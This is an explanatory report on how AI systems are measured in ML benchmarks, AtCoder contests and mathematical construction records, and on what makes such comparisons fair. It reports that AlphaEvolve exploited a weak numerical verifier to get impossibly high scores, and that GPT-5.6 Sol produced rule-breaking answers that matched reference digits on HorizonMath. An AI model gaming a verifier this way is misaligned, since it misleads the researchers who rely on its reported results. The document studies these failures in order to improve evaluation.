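A medal rate stays the same when a submission rises from the bottom of the leaderboard to just below bronze. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) prefer the mean percentile, the average share of human entries that a submission beats. They compared AIDE with five variants that used a small model to predict a program's output without running it. All six agents made three attempts at each of 17 MLE-bench competitions, for a total of 306 submissions.

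Twelve of the 17 competitions produced no gold medals. Of the 31 golds, 17 came from one competition, a task to detect insults in online comments. It had only 50 teams, so fifth place was enough for gold, and nearly every submission by every agent scored well enough to get one. More than half the golds therefore gave almost no information about which agent was better.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. One variant, Fusion, combines several candidate programs into a new one. Here it is beside plain AIDE, with 51 attempts each:

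| | AIDE | Fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gold medals | 6 | 3 |
| Medals of any color | 11 | 11 |
| Attempts without a valid submission | 11 | 2 |
| Mean percentile | 36.9 | 47.2 |

AIDE leads on golds, the two agents tie on medals, and Fusion leads on percentile, mainly because it nearly always submitted something. A difference of three golds could easily be luck, since a single attempt can decide each one. Percentile is probably the better guide for choosing between the two.

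The case for percentiles is weaker for stronger agents. Ko and colleagues' agents won no gold in 12 of their 17 competitions, which reflects the limits of a 9-billion-parameter model and eight hours per attempt. PRAXIST won gold in 19 of the 22 competitions in MLE-bench's easiest tier. That tier includes all 17 of Ko and colleagues' competitions, so PRAXIST won gold in at least 14 of them.

Percentiles also exaggerate small differences where many teams have similar scores. In a task on normalizing English text, an accuracy of 96.4% ranks at the 6th percentile and 99.0% at the 47th. A gold medal can depend on equally small differences. In an image task where 150 teams had a perfect score of 1, a submission that scored 0.99996 ranked at the 87.7th percentile and won no medal.

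### What has changed since the contest

People publish their programs and discuss their methods after a contest, and AI developers may include that material in training data. ALE-Bench forbids agents to open web pages that mention AtCoder or the problem's name, but a model may already have learned from such pages during training. To check for this, Imajuku and colleagues compared each model's results on contests held before and after its training data ended, and found no notable change. An AtCoder organizer on the team also read all 12 programs that reached a performance of 2,000 in the repeated-revision experiment, and none closely resembled a human submission.

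This evidence is reassuring about the models of early 2025, though only a few contests took place after their training cutoffs. It doesn't carry over to newer models, because all 40 contests had ended by April 2025 and a model with later training data has no contests after its cutoff to compare with earlier ones. Reading the code also can't show whether a model had learned which general approach won. *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming* (2024) avoided the problem by testing a FunSearch-based method on a variant of AHC039 with a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash that Google had released before the contest.

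Tools have improved too. *AgentGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) submitted predictions for 16 old Kaggle competitions to Kaggle itself, which ranked them on the real leaderboard, so there was no doubt about whether the test sets had changed. AutoGluon, a free package that trains and combines standard models without using a language model, beat 57.9% of the teams on average. The paper's own agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, beat 71.1%. The 13-point difference is a better measure of what the agent contributed than the 71.1% figure, because anyone can now get AutoGluon's result with a few lines of code.

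AutoGluon's result may also reflect the weakness of many entrants. A Kaggle leaderboard includes teams that submitted only one file, on the first day, so beating half of it is a modest achievement. ALE-Bench reduces this problem by comparing an AI system's average and rating only with those of people who have entered at least five contests. A rank near the top is less affected because casual entrants rarely get there.

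Researchers don't always match the test conditions. For one contest, *AgentDiscover* plots its agents' results on 50 public cases against the winner's average over 5,000 official ones. If the public cases are slightly easier, an agent can appear to beat the winner without doing so. Gideoni and colleagues ran ALE-Bench problems on their own machines and adjusted the time limits so the initial programs would run. Their comparison of search methods is still fair, but their scores can't be placed on the human leaderboard.

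During a real contest, people see each other's scores and may infer that a much better approach exists. An AI system in a replay lacks this information, which puts it at a slight disadvantage. On the other hand, the human scores reflect only what people managed before the deadline. AtCoder lets people keep submitting afterwards, and they often surpass the best score from the contest. An AI system that beats the winning score after a longer search therefore hasn't necessarily found anything beyond human reach.

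### The race to beat 566,997

Several AI systems have tried to improve on ALE-Agent's fifth place in AHC039. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes an evolutionary search that started from ALE-Agent's program and reached 558,026, enough for second place. The new program used much the same algorithm with better details. Its score was only 1.3% higher, but the top scores were so close that this raised the rank by three places.

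TTT-Discover, the system in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, started from the same program. It searched with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and kept retraining the model during the search to make it more likely to write high-scoring programs for this one problem. The researchers used test cases they had generated to choose a program, then submitted it to AtCoder's official judge, where it scored 567,062. As a control, they generated 25,600 programs with the model without retraining it, and the best of these scored 554,171.

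Wizwand's *Heuristic Competitive Programming on AtCoder Heuristic Contest 039*, a page that collects published results, lists an even higher score for a third system, SimpleTES. WILL's *SimpleTES* repository describes the system as a search that repeatedly proposes, evaluates and refines programs without retraining the model.

| Contestant | Score | Place among the original entrants | Starting point |
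|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Agent | 550,647 | 5th | from scratch |
| Best of 25,600 samples | 554,171 | 4th | probably ALE-Agent's program |
| ShinkaEvolve | 558,026 | 2nd | ALE-Agent's program |
| Human winner | 566,997 | 1st | from scratch, in four hours |
| TTT-Discover | 567,062 | 1st | ALE-Agent's program |
| SimpleTES | 567,503 | 1st | Wizwand's page doesn't state it |

TTT-Discover beat the human winner by 65 points, or about 0.01%, whereas the winner had beaten the runner-up by almost 10,000. Many contest programs make random choices and stop when their time runs out, so the same program can score slightly differently each time. Wizwand's page lists TTT-Discover at 567,057 points instead of 567,062. Since the last few digits are unreliable, it would be safer to call this result a tie.

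SimpleTES's lead of 506 points is larger but still less than 0.1%, and Wizwand's page doesn't list how many submissions it took. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) notes that SimpleTES's published score in another contest, AHC058, was the highest of ten independent submissions. If the same was true in AHC039, some of the lead could be luck. Gideoni and colleagues, by contrast, reported the median of three evaluations for each program.

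The starting point matters more than these margins. The human winner began with an empty file, while TTT-Discover and ShinkaEvolve began with a program that already scored 97% of the winning total. AHC058, a production-planning contest, is a better test because TTT-Discover started from scratch there. TTT-Discover scored 848,414,228, which was 0.09% more than the best person's 847,674,723. Without retraining, the best of 25,600 samples fell 9% short of that person's score, compared with 2% in AHC039.

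## How have AI systems done in live contests against people?

In a replay of a past contest, an AI system may have access to published solutions or extra time to search. A live contest removes both advantages. The problem is new, so no model can have seen a solution to it in training. All contestants have the same time limit, submit programs to the same judge, and wait the same time between submissions. The organizers choose the problem, and the result appears in public standings even if it embarrasses the AI system's developer.

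The drawback is that a live contest usually supplies only one problem and one run. Four AtCoder events make up most of the record:

| Event | AI system | Working time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHC047, May 2025 | ALE-Agent | 4 hours | 21st among more than 1,000 people |
| World Tour Finals, July 2025 | OpenAI | 10 hours | 2nd, against 12 finalists |
| AHC058, December 2025 | ALE-Agent | 4 hours | 1st, against 804 people |
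| World Tour Finals, July 2026 | OpenAI | 2 days | 1st, against 12 finalists |

### From 21st place to second

ALE-Agent competed with AtCoder's permission. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the agent came 154th in AHC046 and 21st in AHC047. During AHC047 it climbed from 82nd place, mainly by giving its simulated annealing a wider variety of changes to try. It also replaced part of the score calculation with a quick statistical approximation, so the program could test more changes in the time allowed.

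Sakana AI attributes much of this success to the number of attempts, as Imajuku and colleagues did for the replayed short contests. A person might revise a program only a dozen times in four hours. But the agent sometimes failed to fix bugs, misjudged how long its code would take, or kept refining parts that hardly affected the score. It also struggled with problems that called for something other than simulated annealing.

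Two months later, OpenAI entered a system in the World Tour Finals, AtCoder's annual invitational in Tokyo. The system ran for ten hours without human help and led for most of that time. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it near the end. According to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025), Psyho finished with 1,812,272,558,909 points and OpenAI's system with 1,654,675,725,406. The other 11 finalists scored lower than the AI system.

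### How ALE-Agent won AHC058

In AHC058, contestants wrote a program that plans 500 steps of production. Some machines make apples, and others build those machines. The program decides which machines to upgrade and in what order.

In a simplified version of the problem, the same money buys either ten machines that each make one apple per step, or one builder that adds a new machine after every step. After 20 steps, the ten machines have made 200 apples and the builder's machines have made 190. After 100 steps, the totals are 1,000 and 4,950. A *greedy* method, which always takes the option that looks best at the moment, would never buy the builder if it counted only current output.

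The actual contest problem had several series of such machines. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests, told Sakana AI that the main decision was which series to invest in, both as final targets and as stepping stones. Simulated annealing with small changes is bad at revising that decision because moving a single purchase to another series usually makes the plan worse, and the benefit appears only after many purchases have moved.

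The problem setters therefore expected a solution to compare many overall plans with a fast, rough method, then refine the details of the most promising ones with simulated annealing. ALE-Agent's program also began with greedy plans and refined them by annealing, but it could still change the overall plan during annealing. Besides small changes, it could make three kinds of large ones, which discarded much of the plan and rebuilt it greedily. Its greedy method used a rule called "virtual power", which gives machines credit for future output before they start working. The program also simulated plans very quickly, partly by looking up precalculated values.

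Sakana AI calls ALE-Agent's approach a novel algorithm. It seems less novel from Iwata's account, because the human runner-up, yosupo, also used large changes to escape from poor plans. Rebuilding a big part of a solution is an established technique in operations research. Iwata thought ALE-Agent's varied greedy methods probably gave it its advantage, and was impressed that it went beyond what the problem setters expected.

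Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, expected language models to do badly because a good greedy method seemed to require insight from careful experiments. Nochide did not find that insight in ALE-Agent's logs and thought people's greedy methods were still better. The agent made up for its weaker greedy method with a very large number of trials and an annealing method that Nochide had not anticipated.

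ALE-Agent made its first submission after two hours and immediately took first place in the provisional standings. It then competed closely with yosupo and held the lead for roughly the last hour and a half. During the contest it made 4,773 model calls, about 20 a minute, with 2,654 going to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro. The total cost was about $1,300, including about $1,000 for the models.

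Wizwand's *Scheduling on AtCoder Heuristic Contest ahc058 (official leaderboard)* lists 848,373,282 points for ALE-Agent, 0.08% more than the best person's score. The best person led the next-best person by 0.09%. With scores this close, a different set of test cases might have reversed the top two, though ALE-Agent would very likely have stayed near the top.

### First place and a rating of 2592

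After this win, ALE-Agent's virtual rating was 2,592, which would have put it 66th among AtCoder's active users. AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026) lists the 12 people in the next World Tour Finals, whose ratings range from 2,904 to 3,332, all more than 300 points above ALE-Agent's.

AHC058 was ALE-Agent's first win in a series of contests. The win is compatible with its rating, which reflects results on many problems rather than one. A contestant that usually places in the top hundred will sometimes meet a problem that suits its methods. Singling out that contest afterwards overstates the contestant's usual performance, as reporting only the best of several runs would.

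The rating counts long contests twice as much as short ones, according to AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026), and ALE-Agent had done best in short ones. ALE-Agent's 66th place therefore probably understates how good it was at four-hour problems in December 2025. Sakana AI itself concluded that AI did not yet consistently match the best people, and named tasks lasting several days as a goal.

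### The 2026 final

OpenAI's system returned to the World Tour Finals in July 2026. The heuristic final now took two days, and the organizers chose a problem meant to favor people. AtCoder offered anyone who finished first and beat the AI system a "Humanity Prevails Award" of 600,000 yen, on top of the first prize of a million yen.

Nobody won the award. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) quotes Psyho as saying that OpenAI "completely demolished human competitors". It describes the margin as hard to quantify. Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days of work to match the AI system's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

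Psyho isn't on AtCoder's list of finalists for 2026, so the field lacked the only person who had beaten OpenAI's system the year before. The field was still very strong, with nine of the 12 finalists rated above 3,000. Its strength and the choice of problem make the 2026 result much better evidence than a narrow win in a four-hour contest, although the result still covers only one problem.

The next day, the system also won the algorithm final, in which problems have exact solutions. It solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. The organizers gave OpenAI a "humanity surrenders" award for each final.

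### Why a lead in points is hard to interpret

The algorithm result of five solved problems is easy to understand because it is a simple count. Psyho's 9.5% lead in the 2025 heuristic final is less informative because the percentage depends on the scoring formula.

Under the "Food Delivery" formula, 100,000,000/(1,000 + *T*), a route of length 4,000 earns 20% more points than one of 5,000. If AtCoder had used 10,000 instead of 1,000, the shorter route would have earned only 7% more, even though the routes and the skill of the people who found them would have been the same.

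Percentage leads from different contests are also hard to compare. In percentage terms, Psyho's lead in 2025 was more than a hundred times as large as ALE-Agent's in AHC058. Differences between the problems can cause such gaps. When all the leading contestants find the same approach and compete on details, their scores end up close together. On another problem, one idea may improve a score by 10%, and whoever has it wins easily.

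Psyho's guess about 2026 expresses the gap in time, and "a few more days" is easier to interpret than a ratio of points. This measure resembles the compute multiplier in TasteVal, which measures how much work one contestant needs to reach another's result. The guess is one expert's untested estimate, but an organizer could check it by letting the finalists continue until one of them passed the AI system's score.

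### How equal were the conditions?

News reports often say that the AI systems competed under the same rules as people. This is true of the submitted programs, which AtCoder's judge runs on the same kind of machine with the same time limit, so a developer's data center can't make a program search faster after it is submitted.

AI and human contestants use very different resources before they submit their work. ALE-Agent made 4,773 calls, some in parallel, so it was more like a team in a contest for individuals. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* says OpenAI didn't identify its 2025 model. During the 2026 algorithm final, an OpenAI researcher described that year's system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with no internet access and a small harness for spending more computation on a problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human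 at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports this description but gives no figure for the computation or its cost, so outsiders can't tell whether the win cost hundreds of dollars or millions.

People also get tired. After the 2025 final, Psyho estimated having slept ten hours in three days, according to ITC.ua's *Humans are still better* (2025). In 2026, AtCoder accepted no submissions between 22:00 and 08:00, so nobody had to stay up to submit. But the rules on the contest page still allowed work on the program during those hours. If OpenAI's system kept searching overnight, it gained ten hours of work while people needed to sleep.

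A shared time limit also doesn't equalize preparation. Sakana AI had written standard contest techniques into ALE-Agent's prompts. At ISUCON 2026, a Japanese contest in speeding up a web service, an agent ran unattended for eight hours and took first place. But laiso (2026) points out in *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい* that its developer had spent more than three months on the harness. People prepare too, so the difference is smaller than it looks. One of the 2026 finalists, bowwowforeach, told AtCoder that he spent days off reviewing old problems and maintained a library of code.

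How much these inequalities matter depends on what the contest is meant to measure. A company that only wants a good program can ignore them if the price is acceptable, and $1,300 often would be. The live results are weaker evidence that an AI system reasons better than a person about each attempt, and Nochide's reading of the AHC058 logs suggests that ALE-Agent did not reason better.

The rules also treated the two sides differently. From June 2025, AtCoder banned contestants from using scripts to generate many candidate programs with AI and select the best, but ALE-Agent had special permission to do this in AHC058. People could still ask a chatbot for ideas or have it write code, so some of the 804 people ALE-Agent beat may have used AI.

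### AtCoder's rules on AI

The June 2025 ban was partly a response to ALE-Agent's results. AtCoder (2025) warned that mass generation could make short contests "pay-to-win", since the contestant who could afford the most model calls would have an advantage. Its example of a prohibited method was a script that sends the same prompt 100 times and compares the outputs. Coding agents such as Claude Code were still allowed unless they ran test cases or chose among several candidates internally.

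That distinction lasted about a year. By mid-2026, some ordinary chat services would write a program, test it and improve it repeatedly in response to a single prompt. A contestant could break the rule without knowing it, because users can't easily tell what such a service does internally.

AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) bans generative AI in short heuristic contests, with a few exceptions, starting with AHC070 on 29 August 2026. Contestants may still use AI with a prescribed prompt to translate the problem statement or to convert the contest's tools to another programming language. They may also use approved code-completion features, such as GitHub Copilot's, which suggest the next few lines as a person types. AtCoder bans code completion in its algorithm contests, but allows it here because heuristic programs are longer and AtCoder considered typing all of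 that code too great a burden.

AtCoder plans a "human only" division and a "with AI" division for its long contests. Under the proposal in AtCoder's *Survey on Participation Divisions for Long-Term AHCs* (2026), both divisions would solve the same problem and appear in the same standings, but with separate ratings. Even the "with AI" division would exclude ALE-Agent and similar systems, because AtCoder wants a contest between people and not between AI developers. The onsite finals would either exclude AI or restrict it much more tightly than the online division.

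The divisions would also help researchers. A human score from a contest that allows chatbots is a poor baseline for measuring AI against people, and a worse one as chatbots improve. A "human only" division would keep producing usable baselines if contestants obeyed the rule. Comparing the two divisions' scores on each problem would also give some indication of how much AI helps, although stronger contestants might prefer one division, which would skew the comparison.

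AtCoder doesn't expect to keep tightening its bans on AI, because it thinks writing large amounts of code without AI will become unusual. Once models are cheap enough, it may give every contestant the same fixed amount of credit on an official AI service and prohibit all other AI services.

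## What does a new record in mathematics show?

In a mathematical construction task, an AI system has to find an object, such as a packing, a set of points or a curve, that scores better than the best one known. That earlier record may have taken decades of work or a single afternoon, whereas in a live contest the system competes with people who face the same deadline.

### Packing 26 circles into a square

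One popular task is to place 26 circles of any sizes in a square with sides of length 1, so that they don't overlap and their radii add up to as much as possible. A solution consists of 78 numbers, two coordinates and a radius for each circle. Every circle must stay inside the square, and each of the 325 pairs must satisfy

(*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*y*₁ − *y*₂)² ≥ (*r*₁ + *r*₂)²

which means that the centers are at least as far apart as the two radii combined. The objective function is the sum of the 26 radii.

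A case with two circles in a unit square shows how checking can fail. The best arrangement puts the circles in opposite corners, where their radii sum to 2 − √2, or about 0.585786. Suppose a program submits two circles of radius 0.2929, centered at (0.2929, 0.2929) and (0.7071, 0.7071). Their radii sum to 0.5858, which is more than the proven optimum. The squared distance between the centers is 0.34312328, but the squared sum of the radii is 0.34316164, so the circles overlap by about 0.00003. A scorer that ignored overlaps smaller than 0.0001 would accept this impossible result.

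Scorers have such tolerances because computers normally round numbers to about 16 digits, which can make circles that just touch seem to overlap. A scorer can avoid this problem with exact arithmetic. It treats the submitted decimals as fractions and never has to round, because the condition needs only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A scorer can also use *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit that are guaranteed to enclose it. It then accepts a pair of circles only if the smallest possible left side of the condition is at least as large as the largest possible right side.

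Tiny overlaps in a packing are easy to repair. If no circle overlaps another or crosses the edge by more than a ten-billionth, shrinking all 26 radii by that amount makes the packing valid and lowers their sum by only 26 ten-billionths.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in 2023, evolved a single function of up to about 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a language model. Its May 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. In the paper's usual setup, AlphaEvolve writes programs that search for an object rather than construct it directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. One slow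 call to a language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates.

Google DeepMind (2025) first reported that AlphaEvolve had matched the best-known solution on roughly 75% of more than 50 problems and improved it on 20%. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) objected that the company had published the statements of only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve had improved the solution, and asked how much human time and computing each result had taken. The November paper by Georgiev and colleagues addresses part of this criticism because it covers every problem they tried, including failures. AlphaEvolve matched the best-known result on most of them and improved several.

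| Problem | Better is | Earlier value | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | higher | 592 | 593 |
| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes | lower | 2.9121 | 2.8945 |
| Upper bound in the "minimum overlap" problem of Paul Erdős | lower | 0.3809269 | 0.380924 |
| Lower bound on an exponent for sets with few sums and many differences | higher | 1.14465 | 1.1584 |
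| Area covered by 128 thin triangles pointing in different directions | lower | 0.11921 | 0.11481 |

In one of the failures, AlphaEvolve had to build a long sequence of +1s and −1s whose running totals stay between −2 and 2, whether one adds every term, every second term, every third term and so on. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached 200 on its own, and 380 after the researchers suggested a type of sequence to try. It also found no counterexample to several famous conjectures, but those conjectures may be true.

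Hints made a large difference on other problems too. AlphaEvolve beat the record for sets of whole numbers whose differences cover every number up to some limit only after the researchers gave it code for a known construction. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem used it. They needed no more than a few hours on average to set up a problem, but preparation can take far longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Many of these records therefore came from a person and a program working together.

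### How the verifier shapes the result

Mathematicians usually call the scorer of such a task a *verifier*. It determines which objects count and which ones the search can find. In one problem, the aim is to arrange cylinders so that as many as possible touch. A verifier that only counted touching cylinders would give the same score after almost any small movement, so the score would not show whether the search was getting closer. Georgiev and colleagues used a continuous score based on the distances between the cylinders, and the search became faster and more successful.

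The researchers did something similar for spheres in 11 dimensions. They fixed the number of spheres and gave each overlapping pair a penalty equal to the overlap, so that a valid arrangement has a total penalty of zero. Rounding often keeps the computed total from reaching zero, so they accepted a total below about 10⁻²⁰, which is small enough for a mathematical argument to prove that an exact arrangement exists nearby. They could not remove the overlaps by shrinking the spheres, because all the spheres must be the same size as the central one.

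The results on *spherical designs* have no such proof yet. A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere over which every polynomial up to a certain degree has the same average as over the whole sphere. AlphaEvolve found sets with fewer points than any design in the literature, but Georgiev and colleagues accepted any set with an error below 10⁻⁸. They call these sets high-precision candidates and leave the proof that exact designs exist to future work.

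A weak verifier can also give high scores to invalid solutions. In the project's first problem, AlphaEvolve had to find a function that maximizes a ratio of integrals, which the verifier estimated numerically. Numerical methods typically use a function's values at a limited number of points, so the estimate can be far off if the function behaves very differently between them. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing highly irregular functions with impossibly high scores. The researchers concluded that they should have allowed only step functions with fixed step sizes, whose integrals are simple sums.

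The scores were recognizably wrong because they exceeded an upper bound that mathematicians had already proved for this problem. If the flaw had raised the score only slightly, the result could have passed for a new record. Exact checks are safer but slower. On a different problem, the researchers tried both a fast verifier that used rounded numbers and a slower one that used exact fractions. A search can use the fast verifier for most candidates as long as the final object passes the exact one.

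### How strong was the old record?

Some records are broken because few people have tried to beat them. One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a constant from the study of how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. The published upper bound was 1.50992, and Georgiev and colleagues could beat it for a few dollars with a cheap language model. AlphaEvolve eventually reached 1.5032. A thorough later attempt with other optimization methods did not improve on that, so the new record seems much harder to beat than the old one.

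Another problem is to write *N*!, the product of all whole numbers up to *N*, as a product of *N* factors, with the smallest factor as large as possible. For example, 6! is 720, which equals 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 6. The smallest factor can't be 3, because six factors of at least 3 would multiply to at least 729. Georgiev and colleagues list 20 values of *N* for which AlphaEvolve beat an existing program. Integer programming later found the optimum for each, and AlphaEvolve had reached it in ten cases. For *N* = 450, the existing program's smallest factor was 133, AlphaEvolve's was 134, and the optimum was 137.

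An apparent record can also come from an incomplete reading of the literature. For example, Gideoni and colleagues lowered a bound to 0.3482 by rewriting one of AlphaEvolve's problems. The search systems had improved on one line of work, but mathematicians using a different formulation had already published a bound of 0.3283, and an unpublished result reaches 0.3102.

A new record may also beat the old one by a tiny margin. AlphaEvolve improved the minimum-overlap bound only in the sixth decimal place and another bound only in the eighth. Its first published circle packings beat earlier ones in the third decimal place, and other researchers then refined them in later places. Georgiev and colleagues write that further gains on this problem are "largely a function of computational investment".

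Davis has similar doubts about the 593 spheres in 11 dimensions. The proven upper bound there is 868, so one more sphere barely narrows the range. The earlier arrangements of 592 came from a study of geometric symmetries and from a general optimization method. Davis, who is not a mathematician, suspects that these two approaches are more likely to lead to further results.

A verified improvement is new mathematical knowledge, however little effort went into the old value. Nobody had known that 593 spheres fit, and the fact will remain true if someone later fits 594. But the improvement doesn't show how capable the AI system is, since a simpler method might have found the same object. Plain sampling has matched some of AlphaEvolve's results, and the open-source system of Assumpção and colleagues matched or surpassed its results on five of nine problems.

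The size of the improvement is also a poor guide to its value. AlphaEvolve's eighth-decimal gain was on one of a family of problems about probability distributions. On a related problem it raised a bound from 1.61226 to 1.668, and its solutions for hundreds of variants resembled bell curves. That pattern helped the researchers prove a result about the whole family.

### When does a finite object prove a general theorem?

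An existing theorem can sometimes turn a single finite object into a general bound. The exponent in the table above concerns arbitrarily large sets of whole numbers, but any finite set that starts at 0 gives a lower bound on it:

exponent ≥ 1 + log(*D*/*S*) / log(2*m* + 1)

Here *D* is the number of distinct differences between members of the set, *S* is the number of distinct sums, and *m* is the largest member. The set {0, 1, 3} has seven differences, from −3 to 3, and six sums (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6), so the exponent is at least 1 + log(7/6)/log 7, or about 1.079. AlphaEvolve found a set of 54,265 numbers that gives a lower bound of 1.1584. Mathematicians then raised the bound to 1.1731 with methods closer to the original ones. Their gain was slightly larger than AlphaEvolve's.

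Without such a theorem, finite results can mislead. Another problem is to choose *N* numbers modulo a prime that have few distinct sums and few distinct products. For primes of around a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better than the best general construction, in which the larger of the two counts grows like *N*^(3/2). Georgiev and colleagues believe that this advantage would disappear for much larger primes. It seems to depend on log log *N* being small, which grows so slowly that it is still below 15 when *N* has a million digits. No practical experiment could use primes large enough to show the advantage disappearing.

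AlphaEvolve can also look for general formulas if the verifier tests each program on many sizes. It once found a three-dimensional construction that works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Google DeepMind's Deep Think model proved the formula for the construction's size, and AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, turned the proof into a form a computer can check. The resulting theorem improved only slightly on the earlier result, but it covers infinitely many cases.

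### Results on HorizonMath

HorizonMath, which Wang and colleagues published in March 2026, makes record-breaking a standard test for language models. Most of its problems ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only approximate, and the formula must normally match the number to 20 digits. The rest ask for an object that beats a published value or has properties that no known object has.

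The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, solved 13 of the 113 problems. Seven of these were among the ten problems with known solutions, which Wang and colleagues included for calibration. The other six were new results, which experts confirmed. Four of the six are formulas and only two are optimization results, so the test provides less evidence about optimization than its size suggests.

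One of the two is a new arrangement of the 128 thin triangles. GPT-5.4 Pro, which had at most two attempts, wrote a program that starts from several regular patterns and adjusts the triangles in smaller and smaller steps. The resulting area is 0.10915, 4.93% below AlphaEvolve's record. That record was probably never very strong, because AlphaEvolve needed only an hour or two to beat the earlier construction, and Georgiev and colleagues expected longer runs to do better.

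In the formula problems, a program can match the reference value without finding a formula, simply by calculating the unknown number to 100 digits. Wang and colleagues forbid this and use a language model to look for violations. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex software, 50 of its answers had matching digits but broke the rules, and ten were acceptable. Scoring by digits alone would have made it look six times as successful. The language model that checks the answers can also make mistakes, and even an acceptable formula that matches 20 digits is only a strong conjecture until someone proves it.

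### The race for elliptic curves of high rank

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + 17. Mathematicians look for its *rational points*, whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. Known points can be used to find new ones. For example, the line through (−2, 3) and (−1, 4) meets this curve again at (4, 9). The *rank* is the number of independent starting points needed to reach all the rational points in this way, apart from a finite number of exceptions. Nobody knows whether the rank can be arbitrarily large.

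High ranks are rare. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, one catalog has hundreds of thousands of curves of rank 2 and only 19 of rank 5. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and it took 18 years before he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29. The record of 28 had withstood a great deal of effort, unlike some of the records that AlphaEvolve beat.

Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* tested whether an AI system could set the next record. The system had to submit an elliptic curve and 30 independent rational points on it. The verifier accepts only exact whole numbers or fractions, not rounded values. Epoch AI hoped that a solution would require a useful new idea.

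The record then rose three times in two months:

| Date in 2026 | Rank at least | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | 30 | an internal version of Claude, with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell |
| 23 August | 31 | the same team |
| by 17 October | 32 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li |

The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard lists 30 points for the first curve (*curve #273*) and 31 for the second (*curve #302*), and *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists 32 for the third. Points are independent if their regulator, a number the verifier can calculate from them, is not zero. For the 30 points, it is about 10³⁷, far too large to be a rounding error. The points prove only a minimum rank, but theHigherGeometer (2026) notes that the third curve's rank is exactly 32 if two standard conjectures hold.

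It is harder to say how much of this success is due to AI. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Alpöge and Howell used a relatively simple prompt, but that both know the field well. Quanta Magazine reports that all the new curves came from the technique Elkies introduced in 2006, which finds promising curves by slicing a particular surface. For decades, only one surface was useful for this. Starting in August, Li, a microchip engineer and amateur number theorist, found several more.

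The rest was largely a matter of scale. Li estimates that the searchers have examined about 10 billion billion curves, and by 19 November they had found three with a rank of at least 32. Andrej Dujella, a mathematician at the University of Zagreb, told Quanta Magazine that AI is "now a real participant in the search", but that a person had built the geometric object behind these records two decades earlier. Epoch AI marked its problem as solved, although the new idea it had hoped for was apparently not needed. After the first two records, Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, half expected a new one every week, which would have suggested that someone had an unpublished method for reaching any rank, but that did not happen.

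## What did solver competitions learn about fair comparison?

A new record shows that somebody found a better object, but not which part of the method made the difference. Operations researchers had the same difficulty decades earlier when they compared *solvers*, programs for routing, scheduling and similar problems. Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, likened most experiments in the field to track meets. A researcher has an idea for an algorithm, tests it against known ones on standard problems, and publishes the result if it wins.

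### Races and controlled experiments

Hooker mainly complained that a race between programs shows which is faster but not why. Each program contains every clever technique its author could think of, so two programs differ in many ways at once. Races are also hard to make fair. Differences between computers are the easiest to correct for. Tuning is harder, because an author who tunes the new program to the test problems has to decide how much effort to spend tuning its rival, and nobody knows how much is enough.

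The test problems are also biased, because a problem usually enters the literature in a paper about an algorithm that handles it well. Once a collection becomes standard, algorithms with different strengths do badly on it and often go unpublished, so over time the problems and the published algorithms come to suit each other.

Hooker wanted controlled experiments instead, and took an example from *satisfiability*, or SAT. A SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values makes every formula in a list true. This list has no such choice:

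- *x*₁ or *x*₂
- *x*₁ or not *x*₂
- not *x*₁ or *x*₂
- not *x*₁ or not *x*₂

A typical solver guesses a value for one variable, simplifies the formulas, and repeats, backing up when it reaches a contradiction. Its *branching rule* decides which variable comes next. Hooker and a colleague tested two explanations of why some branching rules work better than others. Good rules might leave subproblems that are likely to have a solution, or subproblems that are as simple as possible. The researchers modeled both ideas mathematically and derived predictions from them. Experiments refuted the first idea and agreed with the second.

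The study used deliberately plain programs that differed only in the rule being tested. Faster programs already existed, so by the standards of a speed contest the study had contributed nothing. Hooker also advised counting the subproblems a solver examines instead of the seconds it takes, because the theory predicts the number of subproblems and the computer affects only the time.

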